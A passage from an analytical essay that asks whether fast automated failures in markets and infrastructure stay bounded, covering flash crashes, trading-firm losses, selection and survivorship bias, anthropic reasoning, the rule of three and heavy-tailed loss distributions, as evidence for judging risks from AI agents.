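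*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) explains how the closures work. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and takes a $10,000 position in a coin. A 10 percent fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange might sell after a fall of 9 percent. If the price recovers within the hour, the trader is still down about $900 because he no longer holds the coin, whereas someone who bought it entirely with his own money has lost nothing.

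The $19 billion overstates what people lost, because this trader adds $10,000 to the total and loses at most $1,000 of his own money.

Prices can also fall too fast for an exchange to sell in time. If the coin drops 12 percent before the sale goes through, the trader's account is $200 short, and the exchange needs that money to pay traders who bet on a fall. When its insurance fund runs out, the exchange covers the gap by closing some of the winners' positions, which is called auto-deleveraging. Hyperliquid, a largely decentralised exchange, closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that the exchange took $45 million to $52 million more from winning traders than it needed to.

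He calls these closures "irreversible and atomic", meaning that each one happens all at once and can't be undone. He contrasts them with traditional clearing houses, where people usually decide how to divide the losses and members can dispute the result in court. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that researchers can reconstruct Hyperliquid's closures from public data, but can't fully audit those of Binance, the largest exchange.

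Binance compensated some customers. Three tokens that many of them had pledged as collateral fell much further on Binance than they should have, and one of them, meant to stay at $1, dropped below $0.66. Under terms quoted by The Block (2025), a customer who lost a position because of these drops between 21:36 and 22:16 UTC would receive the difference between the forced-sale price and the market price at midnight. For a token sold at $0.66 and worth $1 at midnight, the customer would receive 34 cents.

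These payments came to about $283 million. But the wider market had hit its low at about 21:20, according to Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, so traders who lost their positions then did not qualify. Two days after acknowledging the problem, Binance promised another $300 million to users whose positions it had closed (Bloomberg, *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff*, 2025).

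None of this reversed a trade. Binance chose to cover part of its customers' losses, on terms it set itself. The dispute over blame continued into 2026. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reports that Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, called accusations against the exchange "far-fetched" that year.

### The 1987 crash

The crash of October 19, 1987, is the best-known case in which automatic selling may have contributed to a fall that did not quickly reverse. The Dow lost 22.6 percent in one day and took about two years to regain its earlier level. The crash belongs in a separate category from flash crashes because it lasted all day, people placed many of the orders, and shares may have been overpriced beforehand.

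The automatic part was portfolio insurance, a strategy that sold shares as prices fell. Suppose a fund has $100 million and its managers never want it to have less than $90 million. In a simplified version of the strategy, they keep five times the $10 million difference, or $50 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall 4 percent, the fund loses $2 million and the difference shrinks to $8 million. The fund should now hold $40 million in shares but has $48 million, so the managers sell $8 million. If many funds do this at once, their selling causes the next fall, and they have to sell again under the same formula.

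A presidential task force put much of the blame for the October 1987 crash on automatic selling by portfolio insurance programs. Sceptics reply that 19 of 23 major national markets fell more than 20 percent that month, including many where few funds used the strategy. That is good evidence that portfolio insurance was not the only cause, but the programs could still have deepened the US fall and frightened investors elsewhere. Economists haven't settled the question, so 1987 is weak evidence about how bad an automated failure can be. It does show that a market can take years to recover from a sharp fall that involved automatic selling.

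### Who loses when officials cancel trades

In March 2022 the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled within hours, to over $100,000 a tonne, as firms that had bet on lower prices rushed to buy. The exchange suspended trading and cancelled all of that day's nickel trades. This saved the buyers from heavy losses, but a trader who had sold a tonne for $80,000 that morning lost the sale. The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued over their lost profits, and English courts ruled that the exchange had been entitled to cancel the trades.

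Small investors can lose in the same way. On August 5, 2024, as share prices plunged, Blue Ocean, a US overnight trading venue, cancelled every trade that South Korean investors had made after 2:45 pm Korean time. The cancelled trades totaled 630 billion won across about 90,000 accounts, and cancelling them erased gains as well as losses. Some brokers then couldn't restore normal service before the main US market opened, so customers who thought they had sold couldn't sell again in time, according to The Asia Business Daily's *630 Billion Won in Canceled Trades*.

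Cancelling trades does not help investors whose orders did not go through in time. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Exchange System Failure* reported that Korea Exchange delayed or rejected share orders during a sharp fall in March 2026. If an investor tried to sell at 50,000 won but her order went through only at 47,000, she lost 3,000 won a share, yet there is no faulty trade to undo. Officials could only compensate her, and they would first have to establish when she tried to sell and what price she would have got.

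### Permanent losses can still be limited

These cases refute the claim that automated failures always get reversed, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that such failures stay limited. Share trading in Tokyo, Shanghai and Seoul continued after the three brokers' errors. Parity's mistake froze only the wallets that used the deleted contract, and other Ethereum users could carry on as before.

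TerraUSD is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that emergent failures stay bounded. Its own system collapsed, so whether the failure was bounded depends on what counts as the wider system. Other cryptocurrencies lost value, but the largest dollar-linked coin, Tether, averaged about $0.996 on May 12, and USDC stayed slightly above $1. Some of the money leaving Tether apparently moved to USDC, whose total value rose by about $1.4 billion in two days. The collapse was disastrous for TerraUSD's holders and shook the cryptocurrency market, but it did little harm to the ordinary banking system, which had few connections to that market at the time.

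HanMag's failure stayed limited because other brokers had already paid into a fund large enough to cover it. HanMag was a tiny firm, and the same mistake at a much larger broker could have emptied the fund.

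## Are the known cases a biased sample?

People know a lot about HanMag's failure because it bankrupted the firm and led to a long court case. A larger firm might have covered the same loss and told nobody. The known failures are therefore not a random sample, and if failures that ended well are more likely to become known, past recoveries are weaker evidence that future failures will stay bounded. The sample depends on how people name failures, which ones they report, which systems last, and, in the extreme case, whether anyone survives to keep records.

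### A name that requires a recovery

People usually call a sudden fall in prices a flash crash only if the price then recovers. Suppose 100 share prices fall very fast and 80 of them recover within the hour. Journalists call those 80 flash crashes and describe the other 20 as collapses or slumps. Someone who later looks up every flash crash will find a recovery rate of 100 percent. If only 30 prices had recovered, the rate among flash crashes would still be 100 percent, so we can't use it to estimate how often fast falls recover.

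Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome under study. A researcher who interviews only successful entrepreneurs may find that they all took big risks. She can't tell whether taking risks helps unless she also studies entrepreneurs who failed.

The solution is to choose events by how fast the price moved, then check whether it came back. Christensen, Oomen and Renò (*The drift burst hypothesis*, 2020) developed a statistical test for drift bursts, which are short periods when a price moves unusually steeply in one direction. They found about one a week on average across shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. Most of them reversed, which is a much weaker result than if all had. Reversals were stronger after falls with heavy trading, as we would expect if hurried sellers had pushed the price too low.

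New information can also move prices quickly (Rif and Utz, 2021), so some falls that don't reverse are not failures. Suppose 12 of the 20 unrecovered falls in the example were correct responses to news, and all the other falls were mistakes. The market then corrected 80 of 88 mistakes, or 91 percent. That rate is between the 100 percent we get by counting only flash crashes and the 80 percent we get by counting every fast fall.

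This bias affects only some of the evidence. Johnson and colleagues and Braun and colleagues counted large numbers of mini flash crashes whether or not prices recovered, but the UK regulator's study of 40 events included only those with a recovery. People remember Knight and CrowdStrike for the damage they caused, not for a recovery. The bias is most serious when someone concludes from the famous flash crashes that prices always recover.

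### What firms keep private

Regulators investigate failures that disrupt a market, but a firm has little reason to publicise an error that it caught or paid for itself. The SEC described Knight's $7.5 million loss of October 2011 in its order about the much larger failure of 2012. Without the second failure, few outsiders might have heard of the first. How such gaps bias the known cases depends on which failures went unreported.

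| Missing from the public record | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| Errors that safeguards caught in time | Safeguards look less effective than they are |
| Small losses that firms covered themselves | Failures look rarer, but the typical failure looks larger |
| Near misses that only insiders noticed | Disasters look less likely than they are |
| Harm that nobody traced to an automated system | Total damage looks smaller than it is |

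Suppose a firm's trading software makes 1,000 errors in a year. Automatic limits block 990, staff correct nine at little cost, and one disrupts the market. Outsiders see only that one and may conclude that the firm's errors are usually harmful, even though the other 999 never reached the market. Leaving those out makes the public record too pessimistic.

The firm's private records might also show that it was much closer to a disaster than its public record suggests, for example if 50 of the blocked errors would have got through under a slightly higher limit. An outsider would need to know how the firm caught the errors as well as how many it caught.

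The public record probably makes the typical failure look worse than it is, because so many small failures are missing from it. It is more reliable about the largest failures. Nobody could hide the month-long closure of a major stock exchange, so if no one has reported one, it almost certainly didn't happen.

Researchers can avoid some of this bias by looking for failures directly. The studies of mini flash crashes searched price data instead of news reports, and Tully and colleagues detected hospital outages by scanning the hospitals' systems from outside. Neither method would find an error that a firm stopped before it had any effect outside the firm.

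### Are the surviving systems sturdier?

A sample of automated systems that are still running leaves out some that failed badly. Knight is no longer an independent company, HanMag is bankrupt and TerraUSD collapsed.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives an example of when this is a mistake. A man finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is little or no evidence that the diet is healthy, because he could probably have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten people on the diet at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

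A fair study of trading firms would start with a list from, say, 2005 and find out what happened to each one. Survivors can be safer than the firms that disappeared. Suppose 100 trading platforms open in the same year. Half have a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that closes them, and the other half have a 10 percent chance. After ten years, about 45 of the safer platforms and 17 of the riskier ones are left. The average yearly risk among the remaining platforms is 3.5 percent, down from 5.5 percent at the start, because more of the risky ones have closed.

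The survivors are safer as a group. But none of them has had a fatal failure, so someone who looked only at their records might put the risk close to zero. A newly opened platform of unknown quality still has a 5.5 percent risk, because it has not been through the same ten years. If all 100 platforms had started with the same risk, those that survived would have done so by luck alone.

A system can also improve because its owners redesign it after a failure. The best evidence for this is a specific change that would have stopped the earlier failure, such as the price bands that would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010. A few years without a failure are much weaker evidence, since they could be luck.

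Even a real improvement may protect only against familiar problems. Manheim points out in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that computer networks are resilient because engineers designed them to be. But engineers plan for the faults they expect and try not to pay for more backups than those faults require. A network may therefore handle ordinary breakdowns very well and still fail when something unexpected happens.

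Connecting reliable systems can also make an unreliable one. Manheim uses a simple model in which a service works only if all its components work. If it has ten components, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. The service is then almost ten times as likely to fail as any one component, even though all ten could have excellent records.

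### The anthropic shadow

If a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes history look safer than it was. By "anthropic shadow" they mean the disasters we can't find in our past because we wouldn't exist if they had happened.

In their example, there is a 50 percent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in a million years, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 200 copies of the Earth, about 100 would have no eruption. The other 100 would have one, and people would survive on only ten of those. That leaves 110 Earths with people, and only ten of these, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption. The true chance, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high.

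If P is the probability of the disaster and Q is the probability of surviving it, then P is (1 − P + PQ) / Q times the probability that a surviving planet has had the disaster. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can't use history to estimate the probability of an event that would certainly kill everyone. They are mainly concerned with natural hazards such as asteroids and giant eruptions. They think evidence from beyond the Earth, such as observations of exploding stars in other galaxies, is less biased.

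Thomas replies that long survival is itself evidence that the danger is low. Suppose a planet's record covers 22 periods and contains two eruptions, a rate of 1 in 11. Life again has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. The table compares two possible values for the true chance of an eruption in each period.

| | True chance 1 in 2 | True chance 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives all 22 periods | 1 in 515,000 | 15 percent |
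| Chance of exactly two eruptions, if life survives | 28 percent | 2 percent |
| Chance that life survives and there are exactly two eruptions | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 350 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among planets where life survives, a record of two eruptions is much more common if the true chance is 1 in 2. But life hardly ever survives on such dangerous planets. The bottom row combines both facts and favours the lower chance by about 5,000 to 1. So people who find two eruptions in 22 periods should believe the true chance is close to 1 in 11. Thomas thinks the shadow argument is wrong because it leaves out the evidence in the top row.

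Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would exist whatever happened on Earth. She can treat our long survival as evidence that the Earth is fairly safe. People on Earth know the same facts about eruptions as she does, so he argues they should reach the same conclusion.

The Cold War is a more familiar case. Suppose that, beforehand, its chance of killing everyone was equally likely to be 90 percent or 10 percent. Our chance of surviving would have been 10 percent at the higher risk and 90 percent at the lower, so given that we survived, the lower risk is nine times as likely as the higher one.

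Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but two standard approaches give the same answer here if the worlds where humanity survives have the same population whether the risk was high or low. One approach treats you as a random person from whichever world is real. The other does too, but also gives more populous worlds a higher starting probability.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, accepts that survivors should expect to find fewer disasters in their past, but concludes that the ordinary way of estimating risk is probably fine. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the anthropic shadow against three main objections. It suggests that the Earth's climate may have stayed habitable by luck, in which case a fairly small human disturbance could tip it into a deadly state. Thomas's argument seems stronger, because it uses all the evidence in the record, including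 the fact of survival.

We don't need to settle this to judge market crashes and software failures, because almost everyone survives them. If survival is certain (Q = 1), the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives 1, meaning there is no bias to correct. Even if a failure has a 50 percent chance of happening and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone if it does, the result is only about 1.005. If automated trading had permanently destroyed the stock market, economists would still be alive to write about it, so the lack of any such record is evidence that it hasn't happened.

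If Thomas is right, our survival so far would still be evidence that the risk of an AI failure killing everyone is low, but only for the systems people have already used.

### Which failures belong in the comparison?

A reference class is the set of past cases we use to judge the likely outcome of a new one. Every case belongs to many such sets. If a healthy 60-year-old flies small planes at weekends, the records of 60-year-olds, of healthy people and of amateur pilots would give an insurer different estimates of his risk of dying. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem in the study of life elsewhere in the universe, where we have to decide which population we are typical members of before we can draw conclusions from our own existence.

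The record of machine-speed failures also looks different depending on the class.

| Reference class | Examples | How the failures ended |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crashes | US shares in 2010, US government bonds in 2014 | Prices mostly returned within minutes |
| Automated trading losses | Knight, Everbright, HanMag | Markets carried on, but most losses stood, and only Everbright survived as an independent firm |
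| Fast cascades of any kind | The 2010 crash, the 2025 AWS outage, large blackouts | Recovery took anywhere from minutes to days |

Blackouts are a useful comparison because many of them are emergent failures. When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines. If one of these overloads, automatic equipment disconnects it to prevent damage, which shifts more load onto the rest. Each protective device may work as designed while the grid loses power. In August 2003, a cascade of this kind cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most of the cascade took only minutes, but some places had no power for days.

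All three classes support the modest claim that the wider system survives. Only flash crashes support the claim that things return to normal within minutes, partly because of how people define them. Adding blackouts makes the sample larger, but the recovery times of share prices don't apply to them.

Restricting the class to fast failures also leaves out slower disasters such as the 2008 financial crisis. Johnson and colleagues found that the ten companies most prone to very fast price moves were major international banks, and they suggest a hidden link between these events and the wider financial breakdown. This is weak evidence, because bank shares were unusually volatile in those years anyway. But if small, fast failures can help cause large, slow ones, a study that counts only the fast ones will miss some of the damage.

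To decide which past failures to compare AI agents with, we should ask what would spread a failure and what could stop it, before looking at how the past cases ended. Flash crashes may be a reasonable comparison for agents that trade shares, because buyers can profit from correcting a wrong price. For agents that run computer networks or power grids, outages and blackouts are probably a closer match. But requiring a closer match leaves fewer cases, and hardly any of the known failures occurred among many independently owned programs with no central operator and no one who could profit from fixing the problem.

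## How much can a run of recoveries show about the worst case?

Even if the sample is fair and the wider system has survived every machine-speed failure so far, twenty recoveries out of twenty would be weak evidence about the worst case.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose each failure has the same probability p of becoming a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 50 percent, 20 clean failures in a row would be almost impossible, so we can reject that value. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would make the clean record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

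(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Drug regulators use this result, called the rule of three, to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

For 20 large failures, the exact equation gives an upper bound of about 14 percent, so the clean record is compatible with one large failure in seven being catastrophic. Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess instead of a limit. It starts by treating every value of p as equally likely and estimates the chance as (catastrophes + 1) / (failures + 2), which here is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent.

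Even the upper bound is sometimes too low. In one test in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a study of multi-step tasks for AI agents, success had a known probability of 1 in 70, or about 1.4 percent, but never occurred in 256 attempts. The chance of that was about 2.5 percent. From those 256 failures, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 1.2 percent for the probability of success.

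### Why thousands of small events add so little

The bound looks much better for small events. Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 very fast price moves, none of which was a catastrophe, so the bound is 3/18,520, or about 0.016 percent per event.

But people usually want to know the risk per year. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how long a study followed its patients as well as how many it followed. The 18,520 events happened over about five years, or roughly 3,700 a year. If each had a 0.016 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, we would expect 0.6 catastrophes a year.

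The yearly bound is the same however many events there are. If n events happen in T years, the bound per event is 3/n and there are n/T events per year, so the yearly bound is their product, 3/T.

| Events in five years, none catastrophic | Upper bound per event | Events per year | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 20 | 0.6 |
| 18,520 | 0.016% | 3,704 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 200,000 | 0.6 |

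A researcher could raise n to a million by lowering the threshold for counting a price move, but would learn nothing new about the yearly risk. Only more years without a catastrophe can lower the bound. In the 16.4 years since May 2010, it has dropped to about 0.18 a year, or one catastrophe every five and a half years. Getting it down to 1 percent a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

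Using all four decades of market automation instead would give a bound of 0.075 a year. But the rule assumes the yearly risk is constant, and trading was much slower in the early decades.

A low risk per event is also less reassuring when the number of events is growing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that might one day have more than a billion users. If a billion agents each did one task a day, and each task had a one-in-a-billion chance of a serious failure, there would be about one serious failure a day on average.

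The events also aren't fully independent. Braun and colleagues found eight crashes in energy shares within one second, which were closer to one trial than to eight. Statistical testing also works only if each situation is as likely in the tests as in real use, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. If a catastrophe requires fifty shares to fall together while funds are deeply in debt, thousands of brief drops in single shares have hardly tested for it.

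### How far could the next failure exceed the record?

So far, we have classified each failure only as a catastrophe or not. We can learn more by considering its size. The simplest assumption is that the failures are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the same sizes is equally likely.

If n past failures and the next one are exchangeable, and no two are tied in size, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the next failure sets a new record is therefore 1/(n + 1), or about 4.8 percent after 20 failures. *Extremes and Records* (2019) derives the equivalent result for independent draws from one distribution. The shape of the distribution makes no difference, as *A record-driven growth process* (2008) points out, because a record depends only on which number is larger.

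How far the next failure might exceed the record depends heavily on the shape of the loss distribution. The tallest person in a new group of 20 might be slightly taller than anyone in the last group, but won't be ten times as tall. Losses can exceed the previous record by much more. A common model for them is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to x to the power −α. A smaller α, known as the tail exponent, makes huge losses more common. Losses above $10 billion are a tenth as common as losses above $1 billion if α is 1, and a hundredth as common if α is 2.

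Suppose the largest loss so far is M. In this model, the chance that the next loss exceeds k times M is k to the power −α times the chance that it exceeds M at all. The chance of exceeding M is 1/(n + 1), so the chance of exceeding the record k-fold is

k^(−α) / (n + 1)

The table shows the results after 20 failures.

| Tail exponent α | Chance that the next loss is over 10 times the record | Over 100 times the record |
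|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.95% | 0.19% |
| 1 | 0.48% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |

These chances are fairly small for a single failure, but they add up over many. The 20 recoveries are compatible with every row. Someone who thinks a failure 100 times worse than any so far is practically impossible needs evidence that α is large.

Exchangeability can also fail. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers two types of cyberattacker. Most want money, so they attack peripheral targets and cause limited losses. A few want to do as much damage as possible, so they attack the core systems that everyone depends on. Nearly all past incidents come from the first type, while the worst possible losses come from the second. A larger sample of ordinary incidents wouldn't fix this, because most of the added incidents would also be attacks for money.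 Accidents could have a similar split if a mistyped order and a fault in shared infrastructure do damage in different ways.

### What past losses look like

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) examined 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008 in which organisations lost people's personal information. For incidents involving more than about 70,000 people, they estimated a tail exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1. They found much the same pattern in businesses, universities, government agencies and medical organisations.

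When the exponent is below 1 and nothing limits the size of a loss, the average loss is mathematically infinite. At 0.7, for example, losses ten times as large are only about five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size contributes about twice as much to the total as the step before. In practice, the average of past losses keeps jumping as new record losses occur, so it is a poor guide to future losses.

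Stolen records aren't machine-speed failures, but other kinds of loss have similar exponents. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents. Banks' operational losses, which come from failed systems, human error and fraud, are probably the closest match to Knight's loss. In one study of these losses, the estimated exponents for eight lines of business were between 0.7 and 1.2. Six were below 1, but only two by a statistically clear margin.

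Changes in financial asset prices have thinner tails and a finite average, so price recoveries may be a poor guide to the losses firms suffer when their systems fail.

The most relevant recent estimate, which includes the CrowdStrike outage, comes from *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 cyber events that each hit several organisations. It measures an event's size by the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in the data from each year. The fitted curve has a tail exponent of 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare.

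Henderson and colleagues then estimated how often an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data would happen. They put the loss at up to about $200 billion and the average wait at 206 years. But when they repeated the calculation on resampled data, the waits had a standard deviation of 621 years. Two other curves, under which giant events would be much rarer, fitted the data at least as well, and five years of claims is too little data to show which curve is right for events larger than any observed.

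They find the result encouraging, because insurers have coped with natural disasters of that size. They also think the estimate may be too pessimistic, since people react as damage spreads. During the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, for example, companies shut down their computers before the attack could reach them. But CrowdStrike's customers had very little time to react.

### Do losses have a ceiling?

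One objection to these curves is that no loss can be infinite. A share price can't fall below zero, and an outage can't crash more computers than exist. Such limits matter for falls in a share index. The Dow fell almost 10 percent in the 2010 crash, so a fall ten times as large would wipe out nearly all of its value.

For other failures, the limit on losses may be too high to be very reassuring. The CrowdStrike update crashed less than 1 percent of the world's Windows machines, so the limit is more than 100 times the number that crashed. If α is 0.7 and losses have no limit, the chance that the 21st loss is more than ten times the previous record is 0.95 percent. Limiting losses to 100 times that record lowers the chance only to about 0.8 percent. Chen and Wang warn that adding a limit to a model can give misleading results.

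In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) used 619 large data breaches between 2007 and April 2015 to estimate the maximum size of a breach. They put it at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half over the next five years. Below that maximum, the tail of the size distribution was getting heavier, with its exponent falling from 0.57 to 0.37.

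The estimate was much too low. In December 2016 Yahoo disclosed that hackers had stolen data from more than a billion accounts in August 2013, and the following October it raised the figure to all three billion (Benton Institute's *Yahoo says every account — all 3 billion of them — was affected*). That is about 15 times the estimated maximum. The theft happened during the years that Wheatley and colleagues studied, but it wasn't in their data because nobody had reported it yet.

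They had warned that this could happen. Their method can't detect "dragon-kings", extreme events that don't follow the pattern of the smaller ones. They also pointed out that Facebook held data on 1.4 billion users. Counting what the largest companies stored gave a better idea of the worst case than fitting a curve to past breaches.

### What knowing the mechanism adds

Someone who expects failures to stay bounded can reply that we know much more than a count of recoveries. Engineers judge a bridge by the strength of its steel as well as by how many lorries have crossed it. Similarly, we know that a mini flash crash usually ends because the large order runs out and buyers can profit from the low price. This is a good reply, and it can justify much more confidence than the rule of three.

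Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe a formal method for assessing safety-critical software. Assessors first judge how likely the software is to have no faults, based on how its developers built and checked it. They then combine that judgment with the software's record of running without failure.

Suppose an engineer has studied a trading halt and is 90 percent sure that it makes a catastrophe impossible. If she is wrong, each large failure has a 10 percent chance of becoming catastrophic. After 20 large failures without a catastrophe, she should be almost 99 percent sure that the halt works, and the chance that the next one is catastrophic is 0.13 percent. If she had started out 50 percent sure, that chance would be 1.1 percent, about eight times as high. The 20 recoveries are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely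 from what she knew about the halt beforehand.

Safeguards also improve after failures, so the old record may overstate the risk, but a repair can fail or add a new fault. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Littlewood and Wright found in earlier work that it is more cautious to count the failure and assume the repair changed nothing. Suppose a program fails on its tenth run, then completes 90 runs without failing after a repair. Laplace's rule gives a 1.1 percent chance of failure on the next run if we count only the runs since the repair, and 2 percent if we count all 100. The higher figure is too pessimistic if the repair worked, but using the lower one requires evidence that it did.

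An argument from mechanisms applies to a new system only if that system has the same mechanisms. Engineers face this problem when they want to reuse a product with a good service history somewhere new. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a standard that recommends a million hours of operation for the most demanding safety levels. By the rule of three, a million hours without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about three per million hours. The standard also calls for a safety analysis, experience with different equipment, and records of even minor changes.

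*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the conclusion can depend on what happens after each failure. In its example, an AI agent would have to complete four steps to do something dangerous. Testers start it at each step ten times, and it fails every time. If each failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5 percent confident that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1 percent. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts.

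Both results also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the tests can't check it. Generalizing from the market record requires a similar assumption. Twenty recoveries on exchanges with trading halts and solvent buyers are evidence about other systems that have them. For a system that has neither, n may be close to zero, in which case the rule of three can't exclude any failure rate.

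Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, reach a similar conclusion about previously unseen kinds of failure. If an AI system and its tasks stay the same, the chance that the next run produces a new kind of failure can only fall as testing continues. But without test data or further assumptions, the only guaranteed upper bound on that chance is 100 percent, because there could be so many rare kinds of failure that almost every run would produce a new one.

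## Do rules written after each failure keep the next one small?

The forum commenter argues that people fix what went wrong after each failure. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the trading curbs after 2010 supports this. If people do this, each failure that a system survives makes the next one less dangerous.

An exact repeat is fairly easy to prevent once investigators know the cause. But the next failure is usually different, so the rules also have to limit failures that the rule-makers didn't have in mind.

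### The main rules and what tested them

| Failure | Rule | In force | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 crash | Halts across the whole US share market | October 1988 | October 27, 1997: two halts and an early close |
| 2010 Flash Crash | Five-minute pauses in single shares | June 2010 | Knight, 2012: some shares paused, but Knight kept trading |
| 2010 Flash Crash | Cancellation thresholds set in advance | September 2010 | Knight, 2012: nearly all trades stood |
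| 2010 Flash Crash | Ban on stub quotes | December 2010 | March 2012: BATS's own shares still fell to $0.0002 |
| 2010 Flash Crash | Limit up–limit down price bands | April 2013, for large companies | August 24, 2015: 1,278 pauses, many in funds |
| 2010 Flash Crash | Consolidated audit trail, a database of orders and trades | June 2020, when brokers began reporting | January 2021: SEC staff used it to study the surge in GameStop shares |
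| Exchange and broker failures of 2012–2013 | Regulation SCI | November 2015 | January 2023: a mistake with the New York Stock Exchange's backup system led to thousands of cancelled trades |
| 2010 Flash Crash and the growth of automated trading | Europe's MiFID II controls | January 2018 | Citigroup, 2022: controls stopped most of the order, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold |

Regulation SCI requires exchanges and other central market operators to test their systems, keep backups and report failures. It doesn't cover most brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight's order software. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The European Union's MiFID II requires trading firms to test their algorithms, limit their orders and have a kill switch. The UK kept equivalent rules after leaving the EU, so Citigroup's London desk had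 to follow them.

The table partly supports the optimists. The one-cent trades of 2010 have not recurred across hundreds of securities, and the cancellation thresholds later spared other firms most of the uncertainty they had faced that year. The BATS collapse is only weak evidence against the stub-quote ban, because it came from a fault in the exchange's own software.

Rules can also become outdated. The market-wide halts took effect only once before 2020, on October 27, 1997, according to National Law Review's *Trading Halts and Other Trading Restrictions*. The first halt that day came after the Dow fell 350 points, only about 4.5 percent. The rule set its limits in points, and share prices had risen so much since 1988 that an ordinary bad day could stop the market. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year.

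### The rule that did not save Knight

The SEC proposed the market access rule in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, and the rule took effect in 2011. It requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send to exchanges, partly by blocking orders that exceed set limits before they reach the market. Knight's failure a year later was the kind of accident the rule was meant to prevent.

The SEC's case against Knight was the first under the rule, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*. The rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" in place to comply, which the SEC decided was not the same as certifying that the controls did comply. So the yearly certification, which should have made someone check the controls, didn't show whether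 they worked.

The $12 million fine was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost. The risk of such a loss gave Knight a much stronger reason to prevent the accident than any fine could, so its managers probably did not realise how exposed the firm was. A larger penalty might not have made them aware of the danger, but an inspection before the accident could have.

Regulators later found firms that followed the rule in form only. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for control failures that had disrupted trading at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill limited a single order to 5 million shares. That was roughly 63 days of trading, so almost no mistake would have been large enough to reach the limit.

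The rule may still have prevented accidents that outsiders never heard about.

New rules can also create opportunities for failure, because firms have to change their software to follow them. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reported that the New York Stock Exchange made about 30 changes a year to its trading rules around 2002, 73 in 2011, and 35 by early August 2012. The exchange issued three on the day of Knight's failure, not counting the new program for small investors that Knight was preparing for. Most of the changes were minor, and Knight's rivals seem to have coped with the new program. But Christopher Nagy, an adviser to trading firms, told Gandel that firms needed more time to test. The SEC's own policies on automated systems dated from the aftermath of 1987, although government auditors had recommended stronger procedures in 2004.

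### Did the price bands make extreme moves rarer?

Limit up–limit down is the best-studied rule in the table. By design, it prevents trades far from a share's recent average price. It is harder to show that the rule has made sudden price moves rarer or less harmful.

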